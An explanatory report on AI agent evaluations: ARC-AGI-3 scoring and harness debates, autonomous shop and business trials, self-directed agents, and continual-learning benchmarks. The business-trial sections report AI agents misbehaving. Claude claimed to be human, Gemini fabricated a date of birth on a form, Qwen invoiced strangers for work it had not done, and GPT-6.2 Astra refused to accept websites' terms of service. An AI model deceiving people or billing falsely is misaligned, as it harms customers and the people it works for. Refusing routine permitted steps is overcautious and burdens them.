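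Programs did badly for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. Programs of this kind dominated for the next three years. During the 2024 competition, when test-time training became the leading method, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024). In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computation.

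ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve more steps and people need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent, at $0.20 per puzzle. The NVIDIA team behind it generated extra practice puzzles and used test-time training on a model with 4 billion weights. A year later, four teams passed 85 per cent and the best reached 91.25 per cent, according to a winner's press release, FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). General models had already reached that level, with GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

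A static puzzle provides all the information at once, but in most unfamiliar situations you have to act to learn anything. DeepMind tested this kind of learning in 2023 with AdA, the agent that learned games in XLand, a simulated 3D world. Objects in XLand can turn into other objects when they touch, and the designers could hide the rules for this from the agent. AdA got several attempts at each task and could use the early ones to work out the rules. Its weights stayed fixed during these attempts, so it relied on its memory of what had happened. On hand-designed tasks kept out of its training, it improved about as quickly as people did.

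AdA had to discover new rules, but the researchers gave it its goal in every task, and it had already trained on billions of tasks built from the same kinds of parts. ARC-AGI-3 withholds both the rules and the goal, and its designers tried to make each environment different from the others.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, which the Foundation calls environments. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

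The Foundation's original prompt told the model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. It did not say what the keys do or what counts as winning. In a game with the code name cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to reproduce a small picture shown in the corner. The Foundation divides the required ability into four components, which in this game come to roughly the following:

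- Exploration: trying the keys to see what each one does.
- Modelling: working out how the container has to line up before the paint will land in the right place.
- Goal-setting (in fact goal inference): realising that the picture in the corner is the target.
- Planning and execution: finding a sequence of rotations and pours that produces the picture, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

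Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers assumed only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of everyday objects, and conventions such as green meaning "go".

They also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical test related to the shortest-program measures in the formal definitions of intelligence.

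Anyone can play 25 of the games. The Foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which creates a small risk of leaks because those models run on their developers' servers. The remaining 55 are fully private and used only in the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. By this standard, people can solve 100 per cent of the games, as the Foundation often says, but a typical person may not be able to solve all of them.

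### How action counts become a score

The Foundation scores an agent's action efficiency by comparing it with people's. For each level that the agent completes, it calculates:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Every key press counts as an action, including those made to explore, but a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

Later levels get more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose an agent completes four of the five:

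| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.42. Dividing this by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 29.5 per cent for the game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

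An agent that beats the human figure can score slightly over 100 per cent on a level, which can offset some inefficiency elsewhere. The Foundation's April 2026 paper gives the limit as 115 per cent, but its printed formula applies a limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent. A game's score can never exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the total can't go above 100 per cent.

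This formula makes scores hard to interpret. An agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, with three times as many actions as people, would score about 0.7 per cent. An agent can score that close to zero and still have learned something. An agent that completed every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25 per cent. It could reach 100 just by halving its actions, so large jumps in the score don't necessarily mean equally large jumps in ability.

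### Which people the models are compared with

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, reports described the human baseline as the second-best of the ten players. The Foundation's April 2026 paper instead uses the "upper-median" player among those who completed the level, for example the third-best out of four or five. The Foundation's September post on GPT-6 Astra describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level, which is nearly the same. So only the original launch scores use the stricter second-best baseline.

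If five people completed a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions, the change would move the baseline from 24 actions to 30. A model that took 60 actions would then score 25 per cent instead of 16 per cent. People who gave up on the level don't affect the baseline under either rule.

The revised scores differed from those at launch, which Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* lists:

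| Model | At launch | April revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0% | 0.10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 went from third place to first. GPT-5.4's score fell, which an easier baseline can't cause, so something else must also have changed. The Foundation may have rerun some of the tests. All the models scored so close to zero that their order meant little.

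### The rise in scores during 2026

The test conditions also changed during the year. In March, the Foundation said its official scores would not use a harness (the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions). Some software has to connect a model to the game, so the Foundation meant that it would give models no special help. Each of the model's replies carried forward to its next turn. When the Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.8, it also announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

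The Foundation now reports results for two harnesses, defined in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

The results page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without identifying the harness used. Its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, while its 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 comes from the official set-up of July, before the Foundation reported Provider Adapter scores. Plotting these figures would show a rise of 70 percentage points in six weeks. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was about 33 points.

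The November Standard scores come from a press report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, on results the Foundation announced on 4 December. Some of his other figures match the Foundation's results page, and his total number of competing teams matches the winner's press release. The Standard scores are plausible, but less certain than those the Foundation published itself.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Test conditions |
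|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official set-up, as rescored in April |
| Between May and early July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Official set-up, new prompt announced |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official set-up |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official set-up |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
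| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard, from Faisal's report |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not labelled |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard, from Faisal's report |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

Even on the stricter harness, this is a very large improvement in eight months, and the change in the prompt can't plausibly explain most of it. But the improvement was uneven, with scores staying below 2 per cent for the first few months and then passing 60 per cent within a few more. Small differences between models don't mean much, because with 55 games, solving one more game perfectly adds 1.8 points.

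Judging by the scores, the games also measure an ability that the earlier puzzles don't. In July, GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with 92.5 per cent against 90.4, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In November, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A model that is good at inferring rules from examples evidently isn't always good at finding them by experiment, although differences in the surrounding software may have widened these gaps.

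Many other recent models still score close to zero. In October, the results page listed Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42 per cent and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent. The best scores are therefore a poor measure of how far the field as a whole has progressed.

### How models failed in the spring

The Foundation studied the models' failures before scores rose sharply. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how researchers collected the models' actions and written reasoning from the public games and wrote down a correct strategy for each. They then used AI coding tools to compare the reasoning with the strategy, and looked for patterns across games.

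The study covered 160 runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent on the official test, and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent. Two of the three errors are especially relevant to adaptive learning.

The most common failure was identifying what individual actions do without working out how the game fits together. In cd82, a paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the one that poured paint by its sixth, but it never inferred that it had to combine these actions to copy the picture in the corner. In another game, it found the right interaction by move 23 but pursued the wrong target and started tracking a progress bar that didn't exist. Opus 4.7 mostly succeeded at exploration in these cases but failed to model the game and infer its goal.

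Models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, including Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 interpreted a game about key combinations as possibly Breakout, with bricks at the top and a paddle below, and wasted its actions on the wrong mechanics. A person who knew Breakout might make the same guess but would probably drop it as soon as the "paddle" failed to behave like one. These errors fit the Foundation's view that models depend heavily on patterns from their training, but AI tools sorted the errors, and only those from the public games.

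### How Astra compared with people

By September, the best model was winning with fewer actions than people used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

The Foundation had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines, because even an AI that could solve the games would need to explore much more. That was true of brute-force methods, but leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. This might partly explain why the scores rose so abruptly, since a model that understands a game can efficiently complete the later levels, which have the most weight.

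Astra kept notes in a compact notation it invented during play. In one game it recorded the lengths of several moving parts, then wrote its plan as a sequence of changes to those lengths. In another it tracked the turn number, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player was facing. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated tasks into algebra and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 4.7 had missed this step in the paint game, where it knew some of the facts but never combined them into a working description.

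Astra does better than people by this measure, but the comparison favours it in one way. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took, and pressing a key to see what happened was easier for them than thinking hard. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before a single key press, and the benchmark counts only the key press. However, the human baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level, so it overstates how well a typical person performs.

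Astra also cost far more than people did. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the Foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt, plus the bonus. Much of that payment was for people's time, so the two amounts don't measure the same thing. Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn from little experience in a new environment, but not that it uses compute efficiently. The result also doesn't count the experience Astra gained in training, so it doesn't settle whether machines learn efficiently overall.

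### Whether the harness supplies the ability

A model in the Standard harness is roughly like someone playing an unfamiliar game who forgets their thoughts after each move and keeps only what they wrote on a notepad. If they wrote down the last move but not the reason for it, they have to work out the reason again. With the Provider Adapter, the player remembers their earlier thoughts.

OpenAI complained about this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78 per cent. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it argued that agents do best when they remember what they've done. It turned on two general features of its software, one that retains reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the paint game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels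 with both features on.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation defended a standardised set-up as the fair way to compare companies. Part of the dispute was whether the Foundation had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features of Anthropic's. If it had, some of the gap between 7.78 and 30.16 per cent in July came from the interface. OpenAI's claim also calls for care because the tripled score must have started from a figure other than 7.78. Three times 7.78 is about 23, which would not beat Opus 5's 30.16.

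Astra's results make the effect of memory clearer, because the Foundation ran the same model at six settings for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference to the score with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, turning reasoning off gave twice the score of the low setting, possibly because without hidden reasoning the model does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which this harness lets it keep. On the runs where both harnesses solved the game, the model used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

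All this suggests that the Provider Adapter lets Astra use an ability it already has. The adapter's two features are general-purpose and contain no information about the games, and they work on games that OpenAI's engineers were not supposed to have seen. The ability to infer the rules and the goal must therefore come from the model.

A harness can also supply the ability outright. To demonstrate this, the Foundation published one that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, which wouldn't work on any other game.

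The Duke University harness falls in between. It lets a model write programs to search the full history of what the model has seen and done. The Foundation had hired researchers to build general harnesses with three public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a version of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the Duke harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

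The Foundation concludes that success with such a harness on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The BP35 result supports this, but TR87 is not among the three games that the Foundation says the researchers targeted. If that list is complete, the harness worked very well on one new game and not at all on another. This suggests that its success depends more on whether a game happens to suit it than on whether its builders have seen the game. The 97.1 per cent on TR87 shows that the model could read the screen and choose sensible actions. It had lacked a good way to use its history in that game.

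The Foundation still thinks a future general intelligence should succeed with the Standard harness. This is reasonable, because deciding what to write down is part of learning from experience, and Astra evidently does it imperfectly. But people in the Foundation's tests kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies or dates. Scores rose steeply with both setups.

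The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that outside users applied to existing models, and OpenAI later built it into o1. In March the Foundation predicted that the best harness ideas would likewise become part of the models. Which part improved hardly matters for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, but it matters more for the claim that models themselves are becoming better learners.

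### Practice on similar games

Developers could use the public games as models for generating thousands of similar ones to train on, just as the Foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. An AI model trained this way would have a lot of relevant practice before being tested on the hidden games. The Foundation tries to prevent this by making the hidden games different from the public ones, and it says it will never include public-game scores on its official leaderboard. But every game still has the same screen, the same few controls and a series of levels to win, and a developer can prepare a model for all of that.

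Systems built specially for the benchmark show how much preparation can raise scores. In a preview competition in 2025, the best entry was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games by searching widely and relying on chance to find a winning combination. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs scored 72.56 per cent in the 2026 competition. According to FinanzNachrichten, the second-placed team was 1.4 percentage points behind.

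These competitors' systems do adapt, since they had to handle games they had never seen. But people designed the systems for this type of game, and under Chollet's definition of intelligence that preparation should count against them. A system can therefore score high on ARC-AGI-3 without much generality. That doesn't show that Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 got their scores this way, since both are good at many other things, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing what the developers used in training.

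### What the games leave out

Even a model that had never practised on similar games would face only a narrow kind of uncertainty in these tests. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single experiment can show what a key does. In a laboratory or a business, the same action can have different results on different days, and people need repeated trials to tell a real effect from chance. Completing a level also confirms that the player found the right goal, whereas a researcher who has chosen a bad question may not find out for years.

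The goal in ARC-AGI-3 is also fixed, so a model that chose its own goal, such as making an attractive pattern with the paint, would have scored zero. The benchmark therefore provides strong evidence about how well models infer a goal, but almost none about how they would choose one.

The Foundation acknowledges most of these limits. It says Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is a general intelligence. At the launch, it had warned that saturating the benchmark would not prove general intelligence. ARC Prize describes the environments as tightly bounded and says they do not capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

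The Foundation is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. In September the Foundation said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Such tests will be hard to score, because a fixed answer key can't include ideas that nobody has had yet.

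Tests by other groups help show whether the improvement extends beyond the Foundation's own games. AutumnBench, which Archana Warrier and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores a world with no goal or reward, then does a scored task in an altered version of it. The task may be to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, plan a way to reach a particular state, or notice that a rule has changed.

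During the first phase, players must decide for themselves what is worth finding out. This is a little closer to goal selection than ARC-AGI-3 is, although the researchers still choose the tasks that follow. Warrier and colleagues found that 517 people did better than three leading models of the time. Giving the models more computation helped in only some worlds. The comparison predates all the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't show how Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. Models were still struggling with Epoch AI's board game, a more recent test of learning from experience, in July 2026, the same month Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

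## Observing agents that choose their own goals and learn over time

When an agent chooses its own goals, there is no correct answer to check them against, as there is for the hidden goals in ARC-AGI-3. Researchers instead measure properties of the chosen goals or the results of pursuing them.

### What researchers measure instead

Suppose a shop leaves an agent alone for a week with its sales records and no instructions. Each of these measures could give a high score to a poor use of the week:

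| Measure | A choice that scores well | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Counting the vowels in every customer's name | Nobody has done it because it is pointless |
| Difficulty | Forecasting next year's sales to the penny | It is hard because it is impossible |
| Usefulness | Deleting duplicate records | Any checklist would have suggested it, while a better idea might take years to pay off |
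| Skills gained | Practising database searches all week | The result depends on which skills the researchers test afterwards |
| Little human help | Doing nothing | An idle agent never needs help |

Business trials mostly measure profit, which is easy to count. But measuring profit fixes the main goal in advance, so the agent chooses only how to pursue it. Skills gained is probably the best of these measures for the forecasters' argument, because it connects the choice of goals with learning.

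### Agents that propose their own tasks

Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager in 2023 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in whatever order they like. The language model GPT-4 received a description of the character's surroundings and belongings, proposed a task, and wrote a program to carry it out. If GPT-4 judged that the program had worked, Voyager saved it in a library for later use.

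In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. When the researchers replaced its choice of tasks with a random order, the number of items fell by 93 per cent. The choice of tasks mattered a great deal, at least in Minecraft, where you need a wooden pickaxe before you can get stone. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 to discover as many different things as possible, and it had probably seen plenty of Minecraft advice in training.

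OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a language model to choose practice tasks for a separate reinforcement-learning agent. An agent that practises whatever it is improving at fastest can get stuck on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three. OMNI's language model filters out tasks that people would find boring. The agent learned more with this filter than when it practised random tasks or only those it was improving at fastest. In a 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, the language model also writes the code for new simulated worlds.

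*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects that OMNI in effect picks what a person would want to learn next, which may not be what would teach a machine the most. The language model also has no special access to what it is close to understanding. This is a reasonable worry about the long run, but OMNI's comparisons suggest that, in the short run, using human judgments of what is interesting is better than using none.

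By 2025, researchers could leave more of the process to a single language model. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that proposes its own tasks and keeps files from one task to the next. But the paper reports that the agent's prompt always limits the goals it can come up with, even when the prompt is as vague as one about creative impact.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) reduced the prompt further and measured what the agents learned. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and some high platforms. Each agent's first message was only "Begin", and software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Over 30 hours, the software restored the island and cleared the model's context once an hour, so only the agent's own files survived.

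The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes, invented forms of juggling and spelled out their name. Some spent stretches doing nothing, and when prompted to continue, replied with only a full stop. The researchers then gave every agent an hour on each of four goals, and did the same with 13 otherwise identical agents whose notes were empty.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
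|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire, the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | About the same, with every tower above 4 blocks |

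The island started with enough cubes for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals stayed the same. This is unusually direct evidence that the agent had learned how to create cubes and stored that knowledge in its notes.

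Six agents discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump makes it fly much higher, a trick the designers didn't know their simulator allowed. One of these agents took one minute to land a block on the Spire with its notes on the trick and 19 minutes without them.

Notes could also do harm. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got taller after the researchers deleted that note. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms and never got onto one, either in its 30 hours or in the tests.

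The same agent shows how measures of self-chosen goals can give conflicting results. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it checked its list of past drawings and laid out a new one in cubes, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. It would score well on the number of different drawings, but it had stopped learning about most of the island.

The experiment had no group that spent 30 hours on assigned tasks or random actions. It therefore shows that time on the island helped and that the benefit came through the notes, but it doesn't show that choosing your own goals is a good way to learn. The agents also had some direction, because a file described them as curious and easily bored.

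*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that today's language-model agents explore by chance. Their behaviour varies because the model picks its words partly at random, while a curious agent would decide what it wanted to be able to predict and then investigate it. The island agents sometimes came close. One noticed the mid-jump effect, predicted that throwing while falling would shorten the throw, and confirmed it. But an agent also decided that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, even though the simulation has no air. Cloos and colleagues concluded that the agents were better at running experiments than at judging what the results established.

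### Running a business

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how far AI systems can act alone, has run most of the long trials that give agents a broad aim. Its simulation Vending-Bench puts a language model in charge of a vending machine. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, every model failed when the test began in late 2024, and the best one emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in May 2025.

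In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder successor to *Vending-Bench*, the model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Its suppliers may cheat or go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the test mainly measures whether a model can keep pursuing a stated goal for a long time.

Real shops have been harder to run. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, starting in 2025. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claude lost money at first, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. By late 2025, leading models could run the shop at a profit.

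Newer models explain only part of the improvement. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business*, a secondary account, credits much of it to checklists and better tools, such as a step that made Claude check costs before it quoted a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by 80 per cent but tripled refunds.

The improvement didn't carry over reliably. In December 2025, Claude ran a similar kiosk at the Wall Street Journal with a starting balance of $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*. Journalists may try harder than most customers to make a machine fail, but an agent running a shop has to be able to handle such customers.

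In April 2026, Andon Labs put Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, where people made the coffee. Gemini got permits and hired staff, but Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* reports that Gemini had spent over $16,000, including set-up costs and 3,000 rubber gloves, against sales of $5,700.

Other trials let the agents decide more for themselves. Andon Labs gave four models $20 each and asked each one to develop a radio station with its own personality and make a profit. Over five months they took in a few hundred dollars altogether, according to Bug.hr's *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?*. For 84 days, Gemini's station used the same catchphrase in about 99 per cent of its commentary. In AI Village, a public experiment that Sage started in April 2025, four agents' first task was to pick a charity and raise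 money for it. They raised about $2,000, but viewers could send them advice, so it is hard to say how much they achieved alone.

The trial that came closest to letting models choose a business began on 30 November 2026. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money:

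| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. A business that spent nothing would have ranked above all 15, so the ranking is a poor guide to which one had the best ideas. Claude did find things people would pay for, including same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people.

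Counting requests for help would also be misleading. Astra asked people for help 21 times, partly because it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini did such tasks itself, but twice made up a date of birth to get through a form.

Many people would also have failed to start a profitable business in three days, but two looser trials ended no better. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow an existing phone app. The app went from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none made any. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Most of the agents chose to sleep for most of the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

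### Who chooses the research questions

Choosing what to investigate is much of a scientist's skill, so AI companies' own research could provide good evidence of goal selection. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Humans also supervise the work, and a model could lead a project from the first experiment to the final report without having chosen the research question.

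In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". This too is the company's own assessment. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

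An outside review of Anthropic gives a more modest impression than the 26 per cent figure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR heard research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

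According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Both accounts can be true if most of what Claude "leads" is routine.

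Kirgis and colleagues tested the quality of the results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The answers couldn't have been in the training data, and the papers' authors had the expertise to judge the agents' work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

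Two cases are a very small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please. Still, the agents failed even though people had done a large part of the work by choosing the questions for them.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of scientists used Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic, the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", overestimating how new minor variations on existing work were. An agent with this fault would tend to choose unoriginal projects and rate them highly.

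### Improving from one task to the next

Continual learning means improving over a sequence of tasks, as people usually do when they work at a job for a year. An agent built on a language model can do this in different ways. For example, an agent that handles insurance claims could keep all the old claims in its input, which works until the input is full. It could write notes on what it has learned, which works if the notes are correct and it consults them. Or someone could train the model further on the old claims, which changes its weights and may damage other skills.

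The island experiment isolates the effect of written notes, because the context disappeared every hour and the weights never changed. At the Stockholm café, the agent, Gemini, depended on its context. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the excess orders on the limited context window, because Gemini lost track of past orders once they no longer fitted.

A shop's improvement over the years can be mistaken for continual learning by the AI agents that run it. Anthropic's office shop improved, but no single agent became a better shopkeeper through experience. Anthropic replaced the model, and the new model's weights came from general training rather than from running the shop.

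A test of learning has to separate what an agent learned during the test from what it could already do. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 tasks, ordered so that skills from earlier tasks help with later ones. After each task, the agent gets feedback and can add to or revise a library of skills. The researchers compare its results with those of an agent that does every task separately. If the first agent gets 70 per cent right and the second gets 60, experience added 10 percentage points. A stronger model might get 85 per cent either way, which would make it more capable even though it learned nothing from the sequence.

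*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure of gain on tasks that include software engineering, forecasting epidemics and searching databases. Agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Leaving past experience in the model's input worked better on these tasks than systems designed to manage memory. This is consistent with the island results, because the agents with notes there were competing against agents with no experience at all.

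*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 realistic tasks to test several ways for agents to write reusable instructions for themselves. Every method was better than no instructions. The benefits were clearest on tasks with a fixed, repeatable procedure, and the methods struggled on open-ended ones. Using a stronger language model did not reliably produce better instructions. That last result counts against the forecasters' argument, because it suggests that a model can improve on ordinary benchmarks without improving much at this kind of learning. With only 20 tasks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement.

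Some newer tests look more like jobs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 sequences of five connected assignments, written by more than 50 industry experts and covering 89 professional roles. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects and measures how earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it explores and how well it finally performs.

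### Whether the results form a series

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* also lists earlier tests of continual learning, but the oldest benchmark among them is from 2025. These tests use different tasks and measures of improvement, so nobody can combine their results into one curve. Anthropic's research index covers six months at one company. In the island study, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5 on signs of playful behaviour. But Haiku is also a much smaller kind of model, so the difference doesn't show how models of one kind have changed over time.

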